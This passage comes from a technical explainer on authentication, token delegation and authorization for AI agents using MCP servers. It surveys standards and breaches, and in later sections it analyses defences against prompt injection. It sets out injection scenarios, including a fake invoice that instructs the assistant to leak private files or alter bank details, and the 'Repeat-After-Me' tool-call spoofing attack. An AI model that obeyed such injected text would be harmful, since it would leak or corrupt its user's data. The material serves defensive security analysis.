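grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<user-token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<agent-credential>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://mail.example.com/mcp
&scope=mail:read
```

The subject token represents the user, and the actor token represents the agent. The authorization server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The user's token can help by listing permitted agents in a claim called `may_act`. If the authorization server agrees, it might issue this token:

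```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "mail:read",
  "exp": 1796429160,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-17" }
}
```

The `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent. The mail server now needs data from the provider's mail API. Since it may not forward the token, it makes an exchange of its own, with the agent's token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token:

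```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://api.mail.example.com",
  "scope": "messages:search",
  "exp": 1796428930,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the current request, and the inner one acted before it. In this example, authority shrinks at each step:

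| Token | Who holds it | Where it works | What it allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login token | The assistant | Mail MCP server | Reading and sending mail | 1 hour |
| First exchange | `invoice-agent-17` | Mail MCP server | Reading mail | 5 minutes |
| Second exchange | Mail MCP server | Mail API | Searching messages | 1 minute |

Neither exchanged token allows sending, but the assistant still holds the login token. If the assistant automatically requests more permission whenever the model tries something new, the attacker may get a token that allows sending. The authorization server therefore needs its own rule about which permissions `invoice-agent-17` can have.

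The standard suggests limiting scopes but doesn't require each token to have a narrower scope than the last. A careless request can also be very broad, because a client that asks for three scopes at four services is requesting all twelve combinations. If the authorization server doesn't authenticate the client requesting the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

MCP does not specify how servers should call other services. When the *OAuth in MCP* post was written, a request for explicit token exchange support was still open on the protocol's GitHub page.

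### What the chain of actors can prove

Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors for information only. The mail API could reject a request because the mail MCP server isn't trusted, but not because `invoice-agent-17` appears further down the list. A company that wants to restrict that agent has to do so when the agent or the MCP server requests a token exchange.

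The list of actors may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker could combine the actors from two or more genuine delegation tokens into a chain that never happened. Nobody signs the individual steps. The authorization server normally signs the whole token, which prevents an outsider from editing it, but the signature only protects against splicing if the server checked the history before copying it. The risk is probably greatest when a chain passes through several authorization servers that accept one another's histories without checking them.

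*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically. A more basic difficulty is that systems describe actors differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that no consistent format covers the different kinds of token an agent may use. Both documents are first drafts from spring 2026.

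### Crossing into another company's systems

In the mail example, one authorization server could issue every token. But an agent at one company often needs a service at another, whose authorization server by default does not accept the first company's tokens.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client can get an access token from another company's authorization server in two steps. The client first asks its own authorization server for a grant, a short-lived signed statement addressed to the other company's server. It then presents the grant to that server and receives an access token. The second company has to trust the first to make such statements, but it issues its own tokens.

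The IETF's steering group approved this document in summer 2026, and by August it was waiting for publication as a standard. The IETF lists many implementations, including version 26.5 of the open-source login server Keycloak.

A more specific version suits companies that already use an identity provider, the service where employees log in once for all their work applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) lets that provider issue the grant. This arrangement, also known as Cross App Access, was still a working-group draft in May 2026. MCP nonetheless has an extension based on it, called enterprise-managed authorization. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced the extension as stable on June 18.

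Suppose the user's employer has approved a project-tracking server:

1. She logs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant asks the provider to exchange that statement for a grant addressed to the project tracker's authorization server.
3. The provider checks company policy, such as whether her department may use the tracker.
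4. The assistant presents the grant to the tracker's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.

She never sees a consent page for the tracker. Anthropic describes the last step as a single background request with no browser redirect.

The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it, and the Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to find incompatibilities between them. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Claude and Visual Studio Code supported the extension, as did servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

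### What central approval protects against

Enterprise-managed authorization should block several of the login attacks in the previous section. A malicious server can still name its own authorization server, but the identity provider should not issue a grant for one that the company never approved. The mix-up attack relies on misdirecting a browser response, and this flow has none. Employees also can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because they don't choose the account.

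This protection covers only connections made through the extension, so an employee who can add servers by hand can still add a malicious one. The draft also recommends the grant only for clients that can store a secret securely. A desktop assistant like DeskAssistant, which has no such secret, should send the user through the ordinary login instead.

The extension's grant currently identifies the user and the client software, as MCP's ordinary login does, but not the agent. Parecki and colleagues let a client include an actor token but don't define what the identity provider should do with it. They warn that a client might combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated actor's to overstate what the actor is allowed to do.

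Model Context Protocol is advertised as giving employees every server they are entitled to at first login, with nothing to configure. This automatic connection may make action redirection easier, because an attacker who gets text into the agent's context may find more tools to misuse. Administrators could reduce this risk by approving servers for particular jobs rather than for the whole company.

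### An identity for the running program

An agent needs its own credential before it can appear as an actor. Companies already give credentials to programs through what they call workload identity. A workload is any running piece of software, such as a database or a nightly job.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that agents are workloads too. They propose giving each agent one identifier from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group. A widely used existing kind comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and looks like a web address:

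```text
spiffe://deskassistant.example/agents/invoice-agent-17
```

The identifier isn't secret, so the agent also needs proof that the identifier belongs to it. When the agent starts, a separate service checks facts such as which machine the agent is on and which software it is running. If these match company policy, the service issues a short-lived credential linked to a cryptographic key, and automatically replaces the credential before it expires.

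An agent does not need a long-lived key for services that accept its workload credential, so there are fewer keys in settings files for attackers to steal. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents and forbid giving the language model access to any credential.

An attacker who controls the machine can still steal its credentials, as happened at Chainstack. Special hardware can keep a key from leaving the machine, but it doesn't stop an intruder from using the key there.

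Workload identity also carries little information about the agent's task. An agent has the same identifier before and after it reads a hostile email. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate the agent's "mission", usually a request in ordinary language, into a list of permissions, but they leave the method out of their proposal. This is a large omission, because the translation determines how much authority the agent gets.

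SPIFFE is already in production use, but WIMSE's documents are unfinished. The latest draft of *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) was published on October 30. The working group adopted the agent proposal and had replaced it with a new working-group draft by September 2026.

### Tokens tied to a key

A workload credential can also protect access tokens. Unlike a bearer token, a key-bound token works only for a program that has a particular private key. OAuth has two main ways to bind a token to a key.

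With mutual TLS, the client and the service each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. (On an ordinary secure website, only the site presents one.) The service checks that the token is bound to the client's certificate.

With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a small statement for each request. The statement contains the client's public key, the type of request and the address it is going to. The token contains a fingerprint of the same public key:

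```json
"cnf": {
  "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"
}
```

The service checks the signature, computes the fingerprint of the key in the statement and compares it with the fingerprint in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign a new statement, so they can't use the token.

Mutual TLS is harder to use when a company places a proxy or gateway between the agent and the service. The proxy often ends the encrypted connection and starts another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. A signature on the request itself passes through the proxy intact, but Kasselman and colleagues warn that someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to replay it, so services need short time limits and checks for repeats.

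Key binding can fail without anyone noticing. When a client asks for a grant tied to its key, the identity provider's response doesn't show whether the provider complied. Parecki and colleagues therefore advise the client to check that the grant contains the key's fingerprint.

Key binding would help most with tokens that leak through logs or backups. It would help less at a server like Mittwald's, where an attacker who can read stored tokens may also be able to read the keys stored with them. It does not stop the mix-up attack, because the attacker redeems the stolen code himself and can have the new token bound to his own key. It also does not stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected text holds the right key and signs the attacker's request with it.

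| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Standard since 2020 | Broad tokens passed from service to service | Misuse within the new token's permissions |
| Identity chaining | Approved and awaiting publication in August | Reuse of one company's tokens at another | False statements by a trusted company |
| Cross App Access | IETF draft; MCP extension stable | Logins to servers the company hasn't approved | Which agent acted |
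| SPIFFE and WIMSE | SPIFFE deployed; WIMSE in draft | Theft of long-lived keys | An intruder on the agent's machine |
| Mutual TLS and DPoP | Published standards | Use of a stolen token elsewhere | Theft of the key, or an agent that obeys an attacker |

### Authority for one transaction

Even a narrow, key-bound token usually permits many actions. Two IETF proposals would tie authority to a single transaction.

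A transaction token records who started a request, for what purpose and with what details, such as the amount of a payment. A company's internal services pass it along instead of the original access token. A thief who finds a transaction token in a log can't use it to start a second payment or change the amount of the first. The specification was still a draft in July 2026.

The second proposal uses human approval. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, gives the example of an agent that tries to transfer $5,000. The bank refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer. The agent must pass this description unchanged to the authorization server, which finds the right person to approve the transfer. If that person agrees, the agent receives a token for exactly that transfer.

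This is better than a confirmation dialog in the assistant because the bank writes the description and can check that someone approved it. This would prevent an agent from getting a payment approved by describing it misleadingly. The person can still approve a harmful transfer by mistake, and the earlier experiments on approval prompts suggest that many would. DeCock describes the proposal as an early draft.

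### Do agents need new standards?

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with credentials for agents. One token would describe the agent, and another would record that the user had authorized it. They also suggested translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people could inspect, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave open.

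Kasselman and colleagues want to combine existing standards and add only what is missing. Lombardo agrees in *Assembly Required*, arguing that the identity community has already spent about two decades building the necessary tools. The OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes existing standards as adequate for simple agents within one organization, but identifies gaps when agents work without the user present, cross company boundaries or delegate to other agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents.

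The case for reusing existing standards is strong, since every new format gives developers another thing to implement wrongly. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. But reuse works only if agents resemble the software those standards were written for. At the July meeting, one participant objected that the agent proposal confused definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count.

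*MCP's Identity Crisis*, a blog post about the June 2025 specification, criticizes MCP's ban on token passthrough. It found that the official servers of GitHub, Grafana and Stripe took a fixed key at startup, so each running copy could serve only one identity, and it blames the ban for this. The post proposes letting a server check a token meant for the outside service and then forward it, as many company gateways do. It argues that anyone who trusts a server with a user's data should also trust it with her token.

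One answer to the post is that a server sees only the data that passes through it, while a token may let it fetch much more. But the post is right that the rules caused problems for companies whose servers can't open a browser or reach an outside login page. Token exchange and enterprise-managed authorization address much of that complaint. The Model Context Protocol now also offers an extension that lets programs running without a user log in as themselves.

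### Revoking a chain of tokens

When a company revokes a user's token, the tokens that other programs got in exchange for it may keep working. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. An authorization server can add such a link, but the standard doesn't require it.

Suppose the mail server exchanges a user's token at 9:59 for a new one that lasts an hour, and the company revokes the original at 10:00. The new token still works until 10:59. If another service exchanges it at 10:58 for a further one-hour token, access continues until 11:58. Each further exchange could add almost another hour. With one-minute tokens, each exchange would add at most a minute.

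Short credential lifetimes are therefore the simplest defence, and Kasselman and colleagues present them as an alternative to explicit revocation. They suit agents that exist for only a few minutes, because nobody has to remember to delete the credentials afterwards. They work only if the authorization server also stops issuing replacements. Tokens can last much longer, and one example in the Cross App Access draft has an access token that lasts 24 hours.

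Agents that work overnight are harder to handle because the user isn't there to log in again. They need lasting permission, often a refresh token, which a thief or a redirected agent can use to keep obtaining new access tokens while the user sleeps. The WIMSE group discussed a way for programs to reach a user's data while the user is away without refresh tokens, but participants disagreed about which existing standard it should build on.

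An identity provider can speed up revocation by sending a warning to every service involved. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. A service that receives one should stop accepting the affected tokens before they expire. The main specification dates from 2025 and leaves many choices to developers. The OpenID Foundation's members were due to vote in autumn 2026 on a stricter profile meant to make products compatible. A service that doesn't subscribe won't receive the messages, so one old system in a chain can keep accepting the affected tokens until they expire.

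### Working out who did what

After an incident, investigators need to connect a change in one system with the agent, user and request behind it. Kasselman and colleagues would require each log entry to include at least:

- the agent's verified identifier and, if there is one, the user it acted for
- the service or tool and the action requested
- whether the service allowed the action, and any risk information that influenced the decision
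- the time and an identifier shared by all steps of the same transaction
- any later revocation and its cause

Few chains of services are likely to produce such complete records today. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says that existing audits often capture isolated events but don't consistently show delegation or what the user intended.

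Privacy makes this harder when a request crosses between companies. A company may not want a partner to learn the names of its internal services or the email addresses of its staff. In one draft that DeCock describes, the authorization server removes such details before a request leaves the company. The partner then can't reconstruct the chain alone, so after an attack the two companies would have to compare logs. That works only if both kept their logs and can match the entries. If an agent ran for only a few minutes, the logs may be the only evidence that it existed.

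Better logs would also help only partly in a case like the GitHub attack described earlier. They could show which agent read the private repositories and for which user. But to learn that a stranger's bug report prompted the agent to do so, investigators would need a record of the agent's context, which may itself contain private data.

### One provider for many servers

Enterprise-managed authorization makes the company's identity provider the main authority on which MCP servers each employee can use. The company can then set rules and cut off access in one place, but attackers also have a single target. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could approve servers for the whole company, and one who stole the provider's signing key could forge grants for any employee.

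Each grant works at only one authorization server, which can still refuse it or allow less than the client asked for. The client must also authenticate with its own credential, so a stolen or forged grant isn't enough by itself. These checks protect less if the other company accepts whatever the provider signs. Some services automatically create an account for any new employee the provider vouches for, so a false grant could create an account for someone who doesn't exist.

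Authorization servers that exchange tokens carry a similar risk, because they can issue credentials for every service that trusts them. Token brokers, which store credentials and hand them to agents on request, carry it too. A broker keeps credentials off many laptops but collects them in one place, and the Airbyte breach showed how many customers one such store can affect. Exchanging short-lived tokens on demand is safer than storing long-lived ones, because little in a stolen copy of the database would still work. But an intruder who controls the exchange service can keep issuing new tokens until someone notices.

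## What do identity checks leave unprotected?

Many MCP servers have no identity checks, but developers can add them with ordinary engineering. A harder problem is that even a valid token shows only who may act, not whose instruction caused the action.

### Servers that answer strangers

MCP's login rules are optional and cover only servers reached over HTTP. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company's scans had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses on the public internet by April 28, 2026. By May 6 the total had passed 21,000. Censys had started scanning for MCP only on April 24, so much of that rise probably came from finding servers that already existed.

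The probe requested a list of what each service offered but never ran a tool. 11,379 services returned at least one tool. This doesn't prove that a stranger could run the tools, since a server can list them for anyone and still require a login to run them. Some would be dangerous if a stranger could run them. Censys classed 1,056 services as direct interfaces to databases, and about 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`. A few were probably bait. One server that appeared to offer a company's production API keys was most likely a trap for attackers or a test.

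Earlier counts were much lower. Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers, checked 119 by hand and could list the tools on every one without logging in. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization. The companies searched in different ways, so these figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

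### How many servers use OAuth?

The published answers range from about 8% to 30%. The earliest of three studies is Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, from the security company Astrix. Newer figures come from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and from Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*. The three studies counted different things:

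| Study | What it examined | Share with OAuth | What the others used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | README files of 5,205 open-source projects | 8.5% | 53% used fixed keys or access tokens; much of the rest was unclear |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29% used fixed keys or tokens; 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live remote servers | 8.2% | Mostly fixed tokens or nothing |

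Skverer had a language model classify the credentials mentioned in each project's README file. These are mainly the credentials a server uses to reach the service behind it, such as a GitHub key, and many of the projects run locally. The 8.5% is therefore weak evidence of how many remote servers require their own callers to log in.

Padilla's figure is probably too low for a different reason. His scanner left out servers that answered its first message with an authentication error, which removed many of the best-protected ones. Servers without OAuth are also not necessarily open to everyone. In the one scan where he counted open servers, 106 of 464 let anyone call their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

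The figures from Zhou and colleagues are the best available for remote servers. They found candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and kept only those that completed an MCP handshake. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses, which an ordinary login would have prevented.

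Servers that use OAuth often implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers that supported dynamic client registration, a method MCP has since deprecated. They found at least one flaw in every server and 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample doesn't represent all OAuth servers, but the results suggest that the adoption figures overstate how many servers are well protected.

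### Local servers have no login to check

When a user installs a local server, the host starts it by running a command from a settings file. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that this is a flaw in MCP's official libraries. The libraries run any command they receive and detect only afterwards whether it started an MCP server. An attacker who can change the settings, for instance through an unprotected web form or injected text, can therefore run a program of their choice.

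OX estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable but did not explain how it reached that number. Its scan found 7,374 public servers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own competing product. The estimate is best read as a guess about what the scan couldn't reach.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. In a longer reply quoted by flyingpenguin, the company said the design was "a secure default". The developers of several other products gave similar answers. The Model Context Protocol's security policy takes the same position. It states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user chose to run the server, and that the transport "is not a sandbox".

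The maintainers are right that a program that launches other programs must be able to run commands. But leaving the filtering to application developers has worked poorly. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, and OX bypassed both restrictions in one step by using an option of a permitted program. OX also got a proof-of-concept malicious server listed in 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces.

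Better login rules would not help with any of this, because the malicious program is already running with the user's permissions before a token is required. The defences are those described earlier for credentials on the user's machine, mainly sandboxing and care about what to install.

### Authenticated callers and unsafe tools

A server can check every token correctly and still do something dangerous with the arguments of a call. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) tested 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools for this kind of bug, using fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs and watching for problems.

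An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, so it can miss a tool that does something it shouldn't and then returns normally. For example, a tool described as reading files in one project folder might read a file elsewhere on the disk without any error. ToFu therefore uses a tool's description to infer what each argument is for, picks tests suited to a file path, a web address or a database query, and checks whether the tool goes beyond what its description allows.

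The researchers verified 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 of the servers (43%). The bugs included access to files outside the permitted folder, data leaks and ways around command restrictions. Requiring a login would keep strangers away from these tools, but it wouldn't stop an authorized user's agent from passing them a hostile argument it had picked up from an email.

Ananto and colleagues also show that correct formatting does not prove a tool call is genuine. In their "Repeat-After-Me" attack, the attacker writes text in the format that an agent's software recognizes as a tool call, then asks the model to repeat it. The model only copies the text, but the software runs the copy as a real call. The attack worked in all six agent frameworks they tested.

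### What a valid token can't show

Even if every tool handled its arguments safely, a larger gap would remain because identity checks don't show whose instructions prompted a call. The user logs in and consents before the model reads the emails and web pages that may prompt its later calls, and the client attaches the same token whichever text prompted them. Delegated tokens can add the agent's name, but that name doesn't change if the agent starts following a stranger's instructions.

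Consent has a similar limit. In the earlier scopes example, a user who approves `mail:send` for a reply to the print shop also permits a message to an attacker. The permission lasts until the token expires, or perhaps longer if the client can renew it. Asking her again before every message would bring back approval fatigue.

Identity checks are still useful, even though an attacker can trick an agent that holds a valid token. Tokens work like employee badges. A company can limit what each one gives access to, cancel it when something goes wrong and keep a record of its use. But agents also need other protections, because they read far more text from strangers than most employees do and can act on it within seconds.

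### The same injection with two tokens

Suppose the user asks her assistant to find the print shop's latest invoice and check whether the accounts file in her private repository already includes it. An attacker has sent her a fake invoice containing instructions for the assistant to copy the accounts file, along with product plans from a second private repository, into both a new issue in her public repository and an email to the attacker.

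Assume the worst about everything except the code host's token: the model obeys, the host asks for no approval, and the mail token allows sending. The calls turn out as follows:

| Call | Token for reading and writing all repositories | Read-only token for the accounts repository |
|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts file | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the product plans | Succeeds | Fails |
| Post the text in the public repository | Succeeds | Fails |
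| Email the text to the attacker | Succeeds, with both documents | Succeeds, with the accounts only |

The narrow token protects the product plans and keeps everything off the public web. It also leaves two refused requests in the code host's log, which could alert someone. But the user still loses her accounts. The task required the assistant to read that file, so any token that allows the task also allows the first step of the theft. The file then leaves through a different server with a different token.

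A read-only mail token would block the email as well. The user would then be safe from this attack, unless another connected tool could send the text out. For instance, whoever runs the currency converter receives every argument the model sends to it.

Suppose she had asked the assistant to enter the invoice in the accounts file, as in the original example. The token would need write access, and the fake invoice could get the assistant to replace the print shop's bank details with the attacker's. The code host would receive a request from the right user and application to make a permitted change to the right file. Narrowing the token's permissions further wouldn't help, because the harmful edit and the useful one need the same permission.

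Broad tokens are common. According to the NSA, users of GitHub's MCP server grant blanket access to public and private repositories, with no limits by repository or operation. The GitHub attack described earlier depended on this kind of access.

### Policies on individual calls

Per-call authorization tries to fill the gap by judging each call when it happens, including its arguments. An organization might write rules like these for the example:

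```text
send_mail     allow if the recipient is in the user's address book;
              otherwise ask the user
read_file     allow only in the repository the user named
create_issue  refuse in a public repository if this task has
              already read from a private one
```

A program can apply the `send_mail` rule by checking only the recipient. For the `read_file` rule it needs the user's request, and for the `create_issue` rule it needs a record of what the agent has done so far. A single MCP server receives only its own calls, so it could enforce the `send_mail` rule but might not be able to enforce the others. The host has all this information, so it is the natural place for these checks.

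These rules would stop the theft of the accounts, because the attacker's address isn't in the address book. They would not stop the change to the bank details, because that change involves only the right file. They would also fail if the attacker had taken over the print shop's real mailbox.

The NSA advises validating every call against a schema, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use the value. A schema alone is weak because a permitted file path and a forbidden one are both text. A list of permitted commands can also fail when one of them has a powerful option, as the Flowise case shows.

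Stricter policies also interfere with legitimate work. In the test of AttestMCP described earlier, banning all data flow between servers cut the share of tasks the agent completed by about a third. In the running example, such a ban would stop the invoice total from going from the mail server to the converter. Finer rules should interfere less, but someone has to write them and update them as tools change.

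The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol are working on support for such checks. They have a working group on interceptors, which the project describes as the main place to enforce security decisions at runtime, and a proposal for annotations about trust and sensitivity. With these annotations, a rule could depend on whether a result contains private data or text from outsiders, though a malicious server could still label its own data falsely.

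### Gateways

Many companies would rather enforce their rules in one place than rely on every host and server. They can do this with a gateway that all requests between agents and servers pass through. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft recommends an identity-aware gateway that rejects any call without a valid token for the right audience. Microsoft pairs the gateway with a registry that pins tool definitions, so that companies notice when a definition changes.

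A company with forty MCP servers can't be sure that every developer remembered the audience check, but a gateway can apply it to every call and log the results in one format. It can also block outgoing requests to unapproved addresses. A gateway can only do this for traffic that passes through it, so it may entirely miss a local server that an employee installs on a laptop.

Identity checks at a gateway don't fix the underlying problem either. In the replay above, every successful call had a valid token for the right server. To stop the email to the attacker, the gateway would need the same argument rules as before, and it would usually have less information than the host about what the user wanted. If the gateway also scanned results for hostile text, it would miss some attacks and raise false alarms, as other text filters do.

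The NSA's guidance is more cautious than Dhamsania suggests in writing that the agency and Microsoft independently settled on a layer in front of every server. The NSA recommends an ordinary filtering proxy for outgoing connections, but it describes proxies that can parse MCP traffic as limited and still maturing, and advises care in using them with sensitive data. Neither source reports how much delay a gateway adds or how much work it blocks.

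### Tracking where data came from

A different approach assumes that hostile text will reach a model and tries to make sure it can't control anything important. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the running example, a simplified version might be:

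```python
email = search_mail("latest print shop invoice")
total = extract(email, "invoice total", type=float)
euros = convert_currency(total, to="EUR")
add_entry(file="accounts", amount=euros)
```

The second model does the extraction. It reads the email but has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it call one. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the four lines in order. The fake invoice can't add a fifth line that sends the accounts to a stranger, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read the email.

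The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a policy before each call. If the program included a step to send the accounts to an address found in the email, the interpreter could refuse the call or ask the user, because the address came from an untrusted source. A bearer token carries no such information about a call's arguments.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. That trade-off is acceptable for handling payments, but probably not for every casual question.

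Several attacks remain possible:

- **False data.** The attacker still controls the total in the fake invoice, so the program may faithfully enter a wrong amount.
- **Misleading text.** If the user asks for a summary of her mail, a hostile email can distort what she reads without causing any forbidden call.
- **Careless approval.** When the policy refers a call to the user, she may approve it without reading.
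- **Poisoned tools.** The first model needs to know which tools exist. If it learns this from MCP tool descriptions that nobody has reviewed, a malicious server can influence the program itself.

CaMeL also works poorly when the next step depends on what a document contains. For example, it can't turn "Do what my manager asks in her last email" into a fixed program before reading the email, because the email contains the instructions.

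Later systems try to loosen or extend the design. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe FIDES, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes. FIDES attaches trust and secrecy labels that follow the data, and it can block calls with serious consequences once untrusted text has influenced the agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models. They also found that an attacker who can't add a step to the fixed plan may still alter what is on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch of that plan.

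### The NSA's guidance

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA treats authentication, authorization and input validation as necessary but says that agents introduce risks that established defences don't adequately address. It lists access control first among its concerns and notes that many servers with a login don't distinguish between permission to read, change and delete. The guidance describes the November 2025 version of the protocol, so its criticism of session handling is partly out of date.

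It makes nine recommendations:

- Choose MCP projects that someone still maintains.
- Separate tools and data into zones with different levels of trust.
- Validate the parameters of every call.
- Sandbox tools and give them only the access they need.
- Sign messages, with expiry times and protection against replay.
- Filter and monitor each tool's output before passing it on.
- Log every call, with its parameters and the identities involved.
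- Track and patch vulnerabilities.
- Scan the network for open or unauthorized servers.

Several of the nine recommendations depend on knowing who is calling, but none consists only of adding a login. The advice on zones is the most useful against the attacks in the replay. It would separate tools for public information, such as the weather, from tools that touch private records, so a hostile web page would have less chance of reaching those records. The guidance includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work.

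### OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, maintains a Top 10 for MCP. The right-hand column below is an assessment of what identity checks can add for each category and is not part of OWASP's list.

| Category (paraphrased) | What identity checks can add |
|---|---|
| 1. Mishandled tokens and exposed secrets | A lot, through short-lived and narrow tokens |
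| 2. Permissions that grow over time | A lot, through narrow scopes and expiry |
| 3. Tool poisoning | Little beyond showing who published the tool |
| 4. Compromised software and dependencies | Little beyond showing who published the package |
| 5. Command injection | A limit on who can reach the flaw |
| 6. Diverting the agent from the user's intent | A limit on the damage |
| 7. Weak authentication and authorization | A complete fix, in principle |
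| 8. Missing logs | Reliable names to put in the logs |
| 9. Servers the organization doesn't know about | A central list of approved servers |
| 10. Injected or overshared context | Separation between users, but no check on hostile text |

According to an analysis by the security company Equixly, which Dhamsania cites, only two of the ten categories concern the text an agent reads, and the other eight concern the infrastructure. The count depends on how one sorts them, since categories 3, 6 and 10 all involve hostile text. More importantly, a count of categories doesn't measure risk, because one category can account for most of the harm.

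### What to fix first

Companies that sell identity products tend to prioritize credentials. Skverer calls reliance on fixed keys the "foundational problem", and Astrix, which also promotes a commercial product, released a free tool that fetches keys from a vault. Dhamsania similarly advises technology executives to use narrowly scoped tokens, strict validation and a central gateway.

Actual breaches support the case for identity checks. The attackers at Mittwald, Chainstack and Airbyte targeted stored credentials and poorly protected servers, and none needed to fool a language model. By contrast, most of the best-documented prompt injections against MCP agents are researchers' demonstrations. Identity checks also use methods that companies already understand, and companies can check the results, for example by counting the servers that still lack a login.

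A company could finish all of its identity work and still be open to the GitHub attack. Researchers who study prompt injection start from the agent's design. Willison advises against combining private data, hostile text and a way to send information out. CaMeL is built on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled, and it restricts what can happen next. Ananto and colleagues conclude that a tool should treat every argument from a model as untrusted, however it arrived. The shortage of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a successful injection appears in the log as valid calls and the victim may never notice.

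Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists identity failures and the failure to separate instructions from data as distinct threats, without ranking them. Which to address first should depend on the agent. A missing login is the most urgent problem for a server that is open to the internet or holds many users' keys, because anyone can exploit it without any skill in deceiving models. But a better login does little for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send messages or move money, until something also limits what each call may do.
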